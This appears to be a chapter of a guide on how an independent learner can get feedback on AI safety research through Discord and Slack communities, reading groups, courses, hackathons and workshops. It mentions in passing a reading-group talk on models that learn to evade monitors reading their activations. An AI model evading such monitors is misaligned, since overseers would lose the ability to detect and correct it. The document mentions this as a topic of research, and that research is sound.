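If a specialist suggests that negations might explain the engineer's result, she has a question small enough to ask in a chat community. Discord and Slack are chat services where an organisation or a few volunteers run a server (a workspace in Slack) with separate channels for topics and projects. She can post a graph and two sentences in an interpretability channel without choosing a recipient or waiting for a moderator, and anyone online can answer.

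### How a channel reviews work

EleutherAI, now a non-profit research institute, began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe in *EleutherAI* how the group's members develop projects. Someone usually runs the first experiments alone and recruits collaborators once other members take an interest. The project may then get computing time and its own channel. Other members read that channel as a sort of newsletter and step in when they can fix a problem.

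Nobody assigns a reviewer, so feedback depends on somebody noticing a problem and mentioning it. But Phang and colleagues found that the informal tone made researchers more willing to share implementation details, half-tested guesses and negative results, which rarely appear in papers. Somebody in the channel may have already tried a learner's experiment and never written it up.

When an answer comes, it can come quickly. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 173,278 conversations from the chat rooms of eight popular software projects and found that the first reply took 220 seconds on average. Nearly half of the conversations were about Angular, a tool for building websites, and people mostly asked how to use a feature or fix an error. Thousands of people can answer such questions, but far fewer know much about truth probes in small models.

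The average also covers only people who got a reply. Shi and colleagues list the "unanswered monologue" as one of six common conversation patterns. No one seems to have published a response rate for any alignment chat community, either for questions in general or for requests for critique.

The engineer can estimate the reply rate herself, because an open channel, unlike an inbox, shows the questions that people ignored. She could scroll back through the last 20 technical questions from people who don't seem to be regulars and count how many got a substantive reply. If 12 did, the true rate is probably somewhere between 40% and 80%. This estimate is rough, but it takes fifteen minutes and applies to the channel she is about to use.

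### Where an outsider can ask in 2026

*In-person AI safety communities*, a directory by Alignment Ecosystem Development, also covers online groups and rates how active each community is. The ratings below are from May 2026. The AI Alignment Slack has thousands of members and is the largest live chat on the subject, according to *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, a guide on AISafety.com.

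| Community | How to join | Who is there | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI Discord | Open to anyone | Staff, volunteers and outside researchers | Very active |
| Mech Interp Discord | Open to anyone | People running interpretability projects | Very active |
| Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack | Invitation link | Makers and users of research tools | Unclear |
| AI Alignment Slack | Sign-up link | A broad mix, with channels for fields and local groups | Very active |
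| BlueDot Impact Slack | By invitation, for people who take or help teach its courses | Course participants and facilitators | Very active |
| Alignment Foundations Discord | Apparently open | People interested in theory, with a channel for maths questions | Active |

"Very active" presumably refers to the volume of messages, and people can talk a lot without answering newcomers. For scale, EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 members active each month. The institute has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. If all of them use the server, they make up at most about one in seven of its active members.

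EleutherAI is also the strictest about who should talk, and asks people who are there to learn about AI research mainly to observe. Its *Eleuther FAQ* sends beginners to other servers, such as the one for the fast.ai course, and advises everyone else to read the rules, look around, and then introduce themselves or message the lead of a project they like. Someone who wants to know what a probe is should ask on a beginner server, but the engineer has data and a specific problem with it, so her question probably belongs on EleutherAI's server.

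The interpretability servers are easier places to start. The Mech Interp Discord hosts project check-ins and weekly meetings of the Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group, which invites authors when it discusses their papers. The Slack workspace is useful for questions about particular tools. Joseph Bloom, who works on sparse autoencoders, was asked how to get data out of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing what those autoencoders find. He pasted in a reply that a colleague had recently written to somebody else, then asked the person to use the Slack channels next time. If the colleague had posted the reply in a channel, the second person might have found it without asking.

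### Questions that suit a channel

The engineer should ask something that a stranger can answer without reading her report. With invented numbers, she might post:

> I trained a linear truth probe on a 1B model. It gets 78%, or 70% after I match true and false statements for length. 31% of my false statements contain "not", but only 12% of the true ones do. **Should I drop those statements or balance the two sets?** Balancing leaves me with 400 examples. Plot and notebook: [link]

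A learner can post a plot with a question that anyone who has built a similar dataset could answer in one line, and that person might notice something else in the plot. "Has anyone tried this on several model sizes?" would also work, because someone who knows of an example can just reply with a link. She could also post a short plan and ask which step is most likely to fail.

Chat is much worse for a long argument. Several conversations usually run through a channel at once, and Shi and colleagues had to train people to separate the conversations by hand before studying them. Those conversations averaged about eight messages. If the engineer needs four paragraphs to explain why her control rules out an alternative, people will reply to the first while she is still typing the third. She should put the argument in a document and use the channel to ask about its weakest step.

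A channel's members are also poor judges of whether a research direction is worthwhile, because they chose to be there. Someone who asks a sparse-autoencoder channel whether to work on sparse autoencoders will hear mostly from people who still do. Researchers who, like Neel Nanda, have lost interest in small refinements to the method have less reason to read the channel. Its members are still an excellent source of help when an autoencoder won't train.

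### Timing

A question can go unanswered because the people who could answer it never scroll back far enough to see it. Suppose three members of a server could explain the engineer's result, and each reads the latest 50 messages once a day. In a project channel with 40 messages a day, all three will see her question. In a general channel with 400 messages a day, 50 messages cover only three hours, so each member has a one in eight chance of seeing it, and the chance that at least one does is 33%. She would do better to ask in the quieter channel, even though the busy one looks more promising to a newcomer. Getting no reply in the busy channel, like getting no reply to an email, would be very weak evidence about her replication.

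The day and hour of a post also matter. The software developers in the Gitter study talked more on weekdays, especially Wednesdays and Thursdays. A message posted at seven in the evening in Britain reaches California in the late morning, but one posted at seven in the evening in India arrives while most Californians are asleep. A learner who gets no answer within a day can reasonably post once more at another time, preferably with a clearer plot.

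### How regulars learn whom to trust

Someone who gets an email from a stranger can't see her past questions, but members of a chat community can look up what the engineer has posted before. If she asked a clear question last month, tried the suggested fix and reported what happened, the person who helped her knows she will use an answer, and so does anyone else who read the exchange. This is probably the main advantage of staying in one or two communities over posting the same question in six.

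Some servers show a member's standing. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, runs an open-science Discord that isn't specific to alignment. It gives its most frequent contributors the role of "Regular" and volunteers who run programmes the role of "Lead". It also invites members to publish under the affiliation "Cohere Labs Community", so an unaffiliated learner has an affiliation to list on her work. However, a newcomer may mistake the "Regular" role for a sign that a member's contributions are correct, when it only shows that they are frequent.

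The engineer could build a record faster by doing work that a project needs. EleutherAI has listed missing features in the notes for its sparse autoencoder training library and directed volunteers to a channel on the server. A professional programmer might add one of these features in a weekend. A maintainer has to check her code before adding it to the library, so she would also get something close to the code review she has at work. Adding a feature would teach her little about choosing experiments, but the maintainer would then have a reason to look at her probe.

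### Collaborations that began in open servers

Mohammad Aflah Khan was an undergraduate busy with another research project when he saw a tweet about Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI built for studying how models change during training. On EleutherAI's Discord server, he found people whose papers he admired and decided to help with other projects. In a 2023 interview with EleutherAI, he said he was proudest of his bias evaluation work for Pythia. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Khan, Mohammad Aflah*, includes the 2023 Pythia paper and a 2025 paper on how models memorise text, both written with EleutherAI researchers. By December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed him among its technical staff.

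Khan's case shows that an undergraduate could go from joining an open server to working on a major paper. But he was already doing research, and he got involved by contributing to other people's work. The engineer wants people to examine her own work, which is harder to ask of volunteers.

After four months of work on sparse autoencoders, Logan Riggs published a list of ideas for future research. He said his team was discussing the work in an EleutherAI channel, and he invited researchers to message him if they had their own ideas for using the method. One reader replied that he would love to get involved and would get in touch on Discord. Nobody seems to have recorded whether anything came of it.

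Communities naturally publicise the members who did well. Cohere Labs' *From Showing Up to Leading* is by someone who joined after seeing a tweet, expected to drift away within days, and became a community lead over the next three years. People who did drift away don't write such posts. Phang and colleagues mention newcomers with little computer science background who were leading projects or doing core work within weeks, but they don't say how many others tried.

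EleutherAI's figures for its Summer of Open AI Research are the closest thing to a count that includes failures. The idea for the programme came from a conversation in the off-topic channel of EleutherAI's Discord server about newcomers who wanted to contribute but had no obvious way to start. For the first edition, in August 2025, the organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. EleutherAI reports that they accepted 142 people for 12 projects, that two projects stopped after the first week, and that 99 participants were still active at the end.

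By May 2026 the programme had produced at least four workshop papers, with more under submission. The four papers list 27 author names in total, possibly including some mentors. So at most about one in five accepted participants, and one in twenty applicants, had published through these papers. Participants were selected and had mentors, so someone who only joins the server probably has a lower chance of publishing.

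EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* welcomes self-taught researchers and experienced programmers, though applications for 2026 have closed. One of this year's projects, which required ten or more hours a week, compared ways of training linear probes and tested them on questions designed to expose shortcuts. The engineer could look for the people on that project and ask them about sentence length.

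### Wrong answers and lost ones

A newcomer often can't tell who has answered her. EleutherAI's server doesn't strongly distinguish employees from volunteers and outside collaborators, and many people on Discord use pseudonyms. A confident reply might come from the inventor of a method or from someone who has just learned about it. It may also be copied from a chatbot that she could have asked herself.

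Phang and colleagues hope that public discussion catches mistakes, as it does in open-source software when many people read the same code. That only works if a knowledgeable person sees the wrong answer, and by then the engineer may already be acting on it. She should prefer answers she can test, such as "Your probe is reading the full stop at the end", which takes ten minutes to check. If an answer has no obvious test, such as "Nobody works on this any more", she should ask who stopped and why, and look for something they wrote.

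Phang and colleagues found that volunteers who began with enthusiasm often did less over time, delivered late or never delivered. Outsiders also sometimes published ideas from EleutherAI's Discord server without credit. EleutherAI accepted that risk in order to work in public. The risk is small for a modest replication, but someone with a new method might want to put a dated write-up online before discussing the details.

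Good answers on Discord and Slack are easy to lose. EleutherAI's members can search years of discussion because they do nearly everything in text, but web search engines generally can't search Discord servers. Slack's free plan hides messages more than 90 days old. The engineer should copy any useful answer and its author's name into her notes that day, and add the answer to her write-up if it changes the result.

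Whole communities can also become inactive. The directory lists the Alignment Ecosystem Slack, an invitation-only workspace for people building up the field, as inactive. In 2022 a graduate of a training course in Berkeley opened another workspace for people hoping to enter AI safety to post regular updates on their progress. It faded, which its founder later attributed to designing the group from the top down and to members having no shared tool or course to gather around. Members of the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack did have a shared tool, a code library they already used to examine language models.

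Even a busy server can lose the people who made a channel worth reading. EleutherAI reported around its second anniversary that three groups of researchers, including two of its founders, had left to start their own organisations. A learner who gets most of her useful answers from one or two people should ask them for another way to keep in touch.

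## Reading groups and local AI safety groups

If the engineer's plot is on a reading group's agenda, she will almost certainly get comments, because the members have agreed to spend an evening together, whereas nobody in a chat channel has agreed to look at it. But the members may know no more about probes than she does.

A group can review a member's understanding of a paper or a member's own work. Understanding is easier to check because the group can settle most disagreements, such as which layer an experiment probed, by consulting the paper. The group has no such reference for checking whether a member's own result is right.

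### An evening that does both

The AISafety.com Reading Group has held more than 300 online sessions. The announcement for *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327* describes its usual format, in which people introduce themselves, the host summarises the paper for about half an hour, and everyone discusses it and chooses the next one. A group of six could shorten this to make room for one member's project:

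| Minutes | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | One member explains the paper from memory | Presenter |
| 20–55 | The others question her and check her answers against the text | Facilitator |
| 55–60 | The group picks the next paper | Facilitator |
| 60–65 | The engineer states her result and one question | Engineer |
| 65–80 | Everyone reads her two pages in silence and types comments into them | Nobody |
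| 80–110 | The group discusses the comments while she mostly listens | Facilitator |
| 110–120 | Each member names the next test they would run | Note-taker |

Everyone spends about an hour reading the paper beforehand, except the presenter, who spends perhaps three. The engineer needs an hour to cut her eight pages to two.

The presenter works from memory because reading out a summary, especially a chatbot's, shows very little about what she has understood. The best questions make her use the paper, such as "What result would have proved the paper wrong?" In the second hour, the engineer gets five sets of written comments from the silent reading before the most talkative member can steer the discussion.

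If six members take turns and the group meets fortnightly, the engineer's work is reviewed once every twelve weeks. Each review therefore takes her about 20 hours of meetings and preparation. She also learns from the other five projects, but a group like this won't suit her if she needs a quick answer.

### Facilitated courses

BlueDot Impact runs the best-known courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video call with about eight others and a facilitator. They have to apply, and should already know roughly how developers train language models.

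According to BlueDot Impact's *Facilitate our courses*, facilitators need direct experience in the field and knowledge well beyond the curriculum. BlueDot pays them $250 a session for two hours of discussion and three of preparation, which includes reading participants' exercise answers. They can also earn $50 for each private call with a standout participant, up to four per group, so at least half of a group of eight may not get one.

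The course mainly checks participants' understanding, so the engineer would get more from the follow-up, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code, then publish a write-up. Some have reproduced published findings, as she did. Participants meet for an hour each week with about eight peers and an expert. Graduates of the technical course get priority, but others can apply if they know the material.

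The expert who mentors a BlueDot Impact sprint must have published several AI safety projects, according to the job advert *Mentor*. The expert is paid for four hours of individual support with each of the four sessions, so in a group of eight each participant gets about two hours in total. That is probably more expert attention than a learner would get from cold emails. BlueDot promises quick feedback during the sprint, but not a written review of the finished work.

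According to the advert, mentors must also make sure everyone in the group publishes by the end. This helps people who never finish anything, but it gives a mentor little reason to tell the engineer that her project isn't worth finishing.

In an earlier version of BlueDot's AI Alignment course, judges scored each finished project and wrote feedback for its author. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot tested the judges on a sample project before hiring them. Half of the participants submitted a project. Jones thought most participants' research taste had gone from "poor" to "okay".

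BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that BlueDot looked up a few applicants it had rejected in early 2024 and concluded that it probably should have accepted them. The main problem with their applications was that they didn't say clearly how they would use the course to do something useful. The engineer can avoid this by naming the experiment she wants to run next.

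The Better Futures Fellowship, a free remote course that ends with a four-week project, gives each group of four to eight people a "trained" facilitator. "Trained" may mean good at running discussions, so a learner would need to ask whether the facilitator has done any research.

### University and city groups

According to *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, over 100 AI safety communities meet in person, and AISafety.com has a map of them. They vary a lot. Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory includes a research-focused student group at Harvard, a monthly study group in Tokyo, one-on-one mentoring in Hungary, and a Toronto group that combines informal talks with coding.

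Many students still have no AI safety group at their university. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. But Kairos, the organisation behind SPAR, reported in September 2026 that its Pathfinder programme had grown from supporting 15 university organisers a semester to more than 100. Pathfinder pairs them with experienced organisers, who can help them run a group but may not be able to help with a member's experiment.

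Reading groups are usually easy to join. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group*, which started in March 2026, is open to everyone and meets for 90 minutes every other Wednesday evening. Seven people attended one session, and a group that small has time to discuss a member's project if somebody suggests it.

Some university labs let outsiders join their meetings, where the other participants are probably more expert than the members of a student club. The schedule for AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *AI Safety Readings* lists a different presenter each week and papers such as "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability". Anyone can email to join, but the group meets at 14:00 on Mondays, so a learner with a weekday job may be unable to attend.

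### Online reading groups

The AI Safety Evals Reading Group discusses research on how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. BlueDot sponsors it, but volunteers run it independently. Anyone can sign up for a session, suggest a paper or offer to present one. The group met every Tuesday from mid-January to early August 2026 and was still active that autumn under the name BlueDot Evals Reading Group.

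Authors led 9 of those 30 sessions. In May, one presented his paper on models that learn to evade monitors that read their activations. These monitors are similar to the engineer's probe. The engineer could have asked him a question there without writing a cold email. The group also held an evening of small discussions about whatever members were reading. The schedule lists no sessions on members' unfinished projects.

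| Form | Admission | Size | Who leads | Written comments on projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical course | Application | About 8 | Paid facilitator with experience in the field | No project, though facilitators read exercise answers |
| Project sprint | Application, with course graduates first | About 8 | Paid mentor with published projects | Some feedback during the project, with no promised final review |
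| University or city group | Usually open, sometimes students only | 7 at one meeting in Lausanne | Mostly students and volunteers | Rarely advertised |
| Online reading group | Sign up for a session | Apparently unpublished | Volunteers, sometimes a paper's author | None apparent |

### Can peers judge each other's work?

Peers do help each other in classrooms. *The impact of peer assessment on academic performance* (Double, McGrane and Hopfenbeck, 2019) combined 141 effects from 54 studies in schools and universities. The average effect on performance was 0.31 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. That is well below the 0.85 that Wisniewski and colleagues found for feedback between students, but it comes from far more studies.

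The effect depended on what the other students got instead:

| Compared with | Advantage of peer assessment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No assessment | 0.31 |
| Assessment by a teacher | 0.28 |
| Assessing one's own work | 0.23, which could be chance |

The surprising advantage over teachers doesn't mean that classmates' comments are more accurate. Students who assess each other often get more comments, and they also practise judging work, which may teach them as much as the comments do. Double and colleagues found that the effect held up well across differences in factors such as the students' level of education, how often they assessed each other and whether they did it online. An online group therefore probably loses little by not meeting in person.

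Peer feedback may help more with writing. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies, found that peer feedback improved writing, with an effect size of 0.91 compared with no feedback and 0.33 compared with self-assessment. An earlier version, *Peer feedback on academic writing*, estimated its advantage over teacher feedback at 0.46, but the 95% interval ran from −0.44 to 1.36, so either peer or teacher feedback could be better.

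These results only partly apply to research. A student's essay usually has a mark scheme, and her classmates have had the same lessons on what makes a good essay. The engineer's peers, even if they are outsiders to the field, can read carefully and tell her that her graph has no error bars, that her conclusion goes further than her data, or that they got lost on page two. But they have no mark scheme to correct their guesses about whether her question still interests specialists.

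Some participants in BlueDot's 2024 course told Jones that the others in their group were working in different areas and lacked the expertise to help, or that the sessions left too little time for feedback. Many said the main benefit of the project meetings was accountability, because they had to set a goal each week and report back.

Comments from better-informed people don't guarantee a better project either. On the same course, staff had time to review only about half of the project proposals, so they chose them at random. BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful* compares 41 proposals that got staff comments with 40 that didn't. The comments covered how to narrow the project and make it more novel or useful. Judges, who gave each finished project scores from 1 to 5, then produced these results:

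| Result | With staff comments | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| Projects rated high quality | 49% | 60% |
| Average score for communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average score for research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 40 proposals in each group, the true effect on the share of high-quality projects could plausibly range from about 30 percentage points worse to 10 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

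Everyone in the trial had feedback from peers and a facilitator, so the trial tested only what staff comments added. BlueDot Impact suggested that this earlier feedback may have been good enough, that early criticism may have discouraged people, or that staff commented on ideas when beginners mostly struggle with execution. The last explanation seems the most useful to the engineer. Once she has settled on a plan, an hour with someone who can fix her data pipeline may improve her project more than another opinion on the plan.

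Unaffiliated learners should show their work to peers in a reading group or local AI safety group before taking it to a specialist. Peers can catch problems such as unclear graphs and missing controls, so the specialist can spend a half-hour meeting on whether the research question matters.

### When everyone has read the same papers

People who read together gradually come to share the same knowledge and the same gaps. Many groups also start with similar reading. For example, a Toronto group used BlueDot's governance curriculum for *AI governance high-energy reading group 8*. Someone who went there for a second opinion after taking BlueDot's course would have met people with much the same reading list. Jones reports that some governance discussions on the 2024 course became very focused on the United States or assumed that Russia was a bad actor.

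Suppose, for illustration, that each of five members has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw in the engineer's experiment. If their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will notice it. But suppose instead that all the members would notice the flaw if their shared reading list covered it and miss it otherwise, and that there is a 20% chance the list covers it. The group's chance of catching the flaw is then 20%, however many members join. Adding one outsider with an independent 20% chance would raise it to 36%.

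An invited expert can be that outsider. A researcher who wouldn't answer eight separate emails may agree to spend half an hour with eight people who have all read his paper. But he is a poor choice for finding its weaknesses, so it also helps to find someone who disagrees with him. In February 2026, the AI Safety Evals Reading Group discussed a well-known study of how long a task AI systems can complete. The study was by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the presenter was Nathan Witkin, who had written a critique called "Against the METR graph". The group returned to the study the following week with a different presenter.

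In *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the host and a participant who disagreed with him gave a joint presentation on a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They had put quite a bit of work into understanding each other beforehand, which probably kept them from talking past each other during the session.

If no real critic is available, a member can play the critic. She should bring one objection and one source that supports it from outside the group's reading list. Otherwise she is likely to repeat doubts that everyone already has. Members should take turns, or the group will start to discount objections that always come from the same person.

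Written predictions also help keep people from adjusting their opinions to whoever speaks first. Before the discussion, each member could privately write down the chance that the engineer's probe will stay above 65% accuracy once she balances the negations. If the answers are 80%, 75%, 70%, 40% and 30%, the group should start by asking whoever wrote 30% to explain why. In an open discussion, that person might have kept quiet after hearing three confident colleagues.

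Predictions also let members check some of their judgments against a known answer, which research otherwise doesn't provide. The engineer runs the test, and at the next meeting everyone sees who was right. One result is little evidence of anyone's judgment, but after twenty the members will have a fair idea of whose doubts to take seriously and some evidence about their own calibration. This only works for questions that an experiment can settle soon, which rules out asking whether truth probes were worth studying.

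### If there is no group nearby

A learner far from any group can join one online, though time zones rule some out. The AISafety.com group advertises a start time of 20:45 Central European Time, which is 11:45 in California and 01:15 the next morning in India. Alignment Ecosystem Development listed the group as fortnightly in March 2026, so the schedule may have changed. BlueDot forms groups across time zones based on when participants are free.

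The engineer can also start a group herself. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative lists the main drawbacks of founding a university group as the time it takes and the discomfort of speaking in public and becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. A reading group on a video call avoids most of these. She could ask people in an interpretability channel or from a course whether five of them want to read one paper a fortnight and take turns showing their work.

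Six people is a sensible size for a new reading group. On BlueDot's 2024 course, which selected its participants, 67% attended the eighth session. At that rate, a group of six would have about four people at that session, and a group of four would have fewer than three. BlueDot had to break up some groups that became too small, which frustrated their members.

The first meeting should require little effort from attendees. AI Safety Hong Kong began with a widely read essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and went for drinks afterwards. The Toronto group reads each item during the meeting, which is slower but means nobody arrives unprepared. A group that wants to review projects should put one on the agenda by the second or third meeting, before members get used to only discussing papers.

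Larger groups can get help:

- AI Safety Collab has let local organisers sign up in about 15 minutes to run an introductory course, while it handled applications and the online systems.
- The Pathfinder Fellowship has offered university groups $500 to start with, plus a mentor for the organiser.
- BlueDot Impact gives grants of up to $20,000 for projects and events.
- Students can book a 20-minute call with the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began in the United States but accepts enquiries from elsewhere.

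Someone who can't find five people for a group can exchange reviews with one other person. The two could swap two-page summaries once a month and each spend an hour writing comments. This would take each person about three hours a month, including writing the summary.

The engineer can grade her own write-up even if she works alone. BlueDot's judges scored communication, relevance and research quality, and counted research quality double. She could write down what a 3 and a 5 would look like on each criterion, then reread her work, preferably after leaving it for a week. Self-assessment did somewhat worse than peer feedback in the writing studies, but she may well notice the graph without error bars before she asks a stranger to read the write-up.

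## Hackathons, workshop submissions and draft-review services

Hackathon judges and workshop reviewers, unlike the people who get the engineer's emails or scroll past her posts, have agreed to read whatever the organisers send them. She can count on someone opening her report, though they may spend only 20 minutes on it.

### Submitting a weekend project

Apart Research, a non-profit that studies manipulation by AI systems, also runs weekend hackathons called sprints. Anyone can join for free. The next is the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), from 11 to 13 December. Teams must upload a title, a short summary and a PDF report by the end of Sunday, and can add code, slides and a recorded talk. The form requires only one name, so people can apparently enter alone.

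Each sprint has a theme. December's is how to tell AI agents that act on their own from agents that a person is steering, and November's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* was about groups of agents that negotiate and trade. Truth probes fit neither theme, but Apart has held a hackathon with the interpretability company Goodfire, so the engineer could wait for a similar one. She would need a question she can answer in a weekend, such as whether balancing the negations changes her probe's score.

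Many entrants are beginners. *Running the Bogota hub*, an organiser's account of one in-person site, reports that 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, only 2 had published work on AI safety, and 9 had at most taken a course or read about it. The organiser had never been to a hackathon before.

### How judges score a report

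In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging a September sprint on responding to AI incidents, which had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart sent him eight reports and told him to expect to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each, including writing comments. He gave each report three scores from 1 to 5, for how much the project would matter if it worked, how soundly the team carried it out, and how clearly they wrote it up.

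Apart's published scoring guide defines a 3 as solid work for a competent team in a weekend. Apart expects no more than about 5–10% of projects to earn a 5 on any criterion. In his first pass, Schipper gave no 5s and averaged 2.4 for execution. He thought two of the eight projects were sound.

These stated standards make a score easier to interpret than karma. A team with a 2 for execution knows that a judge found the work weaker than Apart expects from a weekend's work, while 11 points on a forum post could mean many things. But the score is still one person's opinion, and Schipper found that his own standard for clarity had slipped between the first four reports and the last four.

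Schipper asked the same questions of every report, including whether an outsider could check the main claim and whether the team said what the work did not show. Beginners might neglect the second question, but a report must acknowledge its limitations to get a 3 for execution from Apart. The engineer could do this in a sentence: "We balanced negations but not topics, so the probe may still be picking up topic."

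### What comes back to the team

Judges also write comments, which Apart passes on to teams anonymously. Apart aims to send every team feedback, but can't if the assigned judge never files a review. For *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, an Apart hackathon earlier in 2026, the organisers promised to evaluate every project but wouldn't guarantee written feedback, because they expected too many submissions. Apart doesn't seem to publish what share of teams get comments or how long they wait.

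Hackathon judges' comments may contain little critique. Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* quotes two judges on a leading project. One praised its range and technical side and ended with "Great job!", and the other complimented the clear write-up and careful documentation. Judges are probably harsher in private about weaker projects. Even so, someone with 25 minutes to read and comment on a report can notice a missing control but is unlikely to find a bug in the code.

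The best hackathon teams get much more help. Apart Research describes its programmes as a funnel. By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in its hackathons and 105 of them, or about 2%, had become fellows. According to Apart's *Blogpost Studio Application*, invited teams had about two weeks to turn their project into a blog post. They received feedback on the post, which also served as their application to the Studio, a programme of four to six weeks for developing a research proposal. The fellowship then lasted four to six months and aimed at a conference paper. By December 2026, Apart's website listed fellowships among its programmes but not the Studio.

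Detailed feedback therefore goes mostly to teams the judges already like. A team in the middle of the ranking gets at most one set of comments and has no obvious way to ask the anonymous judge about them.

The organisers of the *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, held in January 2026, offered top teams a place at a workshop in Paris the following month. Everyone else has to submit to workshops in the usual way, which doesn't require taking part in a hackathon.

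### Conference workshops

The large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, host workshops on narrower subjects such as interpretability. Authors don't need a degree or an affiliation to submit. At most workshops the reviewers don't see who wrote a paper, so the engineer's lack of credentials shouldn't count against her. A short paper is usually about four pages plus references, and a long one eight or nine. She would probably spend 10 to 15 hours cutting her write-up, moving it into the workshop's template and comparing her result with earlier papers.

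She could then expect two or three reviews, each between a few sentences and a page long, and a decision in about a month. Many workshops seem to accept more than half of submissions, though few publish their acceptance rates. Most workshop papers don't count as formal publications, so she could still submit a longer version elsewhere.

With acceptance rates like these, acceptance is only modest evidence of quality. Suppose a workshop accepts 80% of good papers and 45% of weak ones. If the engineer was 25% confident that her replication was good, an acceptance would raise that to 37% and a rejection would lower it to 11%. Rejection is the stronger evidence, but the reviews are more useful than either decision because a reviewer may point out what else her probe could be detecting.

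Full conference papers take longer to review. AAAI, another large AI conference, had an alignment track at its 2026 meeting, with full papers due by 1 August 2025. The first rejections came six weeks after the deadline, and everyone else got a final decision 14 weeks after it.

Many alignment researchers skip peer review for this reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. According to the article, one reason researchers outside universities have given for not publishing at conferences is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. That is hardly true of someone who works alone, so waiting a month for two or three readers is much more worthwhile for her.

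### Hurdles for a first-time author

Most of these conferences and workshops take submissions through the website OpenReview. A new account without an institutional email address must go through moderation, which can take up to two weeks. An unaffiliated learner who signs up on the day of the deadline may be unable to submit.

The engineer may also have to review other people's papers. Conferences often recruit reviewers from the authors, and Transformer notes that the work is hard, unpaid and obligatory, and that some academics now hand it to ChatGPT. The duty usually falls on people who have published before, but some workshops ask for a reviewer from every submission. Reviewing could take her an evening or two per paper. It would also show her other people's unfinished work, which she rarely sees.

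Posting a preprint is a bigger obstacle. Workshops generally don't require one, but a learner may want a dated public copy of her paper. An unaffiliated author normally needs an endorsement from an established author in the same subject before posting a first paper on arXiv, the main repository in the field. The engineer would have to find an endorser through the same emails and meetings she is using to find a reader. A specialist who has already commented on her probe is the natural person to ask.

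Getting a paper accepted can also be expensive, since workshops normally expect an author to present it in person, and registration alone can cost several hundred dollars. Learners may want to check whether a workshop allows remote presentation before they submit.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

The Alignment Journal, which MacKinlay and Riedel announced, has started work later than they hoped. In September 2026 it was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They decline some kinds of paper without peer review, including interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

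The engineer's write-up is that kind of paper. The journal welcomes refutations of published results, but her finding that the probe scored 8 points lower once she matched sentence lengths falls well short of refuting the original. She would need a general argument, perhaps a bound on how much sentence length could contribute to any probe's accuracy, with her experiment as an illustration. Submissions must also be on a standard preprint repository, so she would again face the problem of getting an endorsement.

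The journal may offer the most careful review available to a learner who has a theoretical result and doesn't know the reviewers. Its founders have suggested paying reviewers $100 per review plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and a further $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders also plan to pay one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers.

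The founders tested a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports arrived promptly, perhaps partly because of the conference deadline, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards. The founders suspect that tying payment to the whole exchange might help. If reviewers stopped replying after the first report, a learner would lose her chance to ask what a criticism meant.

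The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research, mostly in the social sciences, and may eventually become another venue for technical alignment work. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), it was considering whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the new journal.

### Getting comments on a draft

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, tried to recreate the conversations researchers have at work. Frances Lorenz, who wrote its announcement, argued that independent researchers miss "incidental feedback", the remarks colleagues make over lunch about ideas that aren't ready to write up. An email or scheduled call is a poor substitute, because the learner explains the background, the other person responds, and the two may never speak again.

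The organisation planned video events of about 90 minutes. A host would briefly present some work and then discuss it freely with the participants, who could leave at any time, including at a break after 45 minutes. AI Safety Support would organise the events and send the invitations. If many of the same people kept coming, they would get to know each other's projects and could skip the background.

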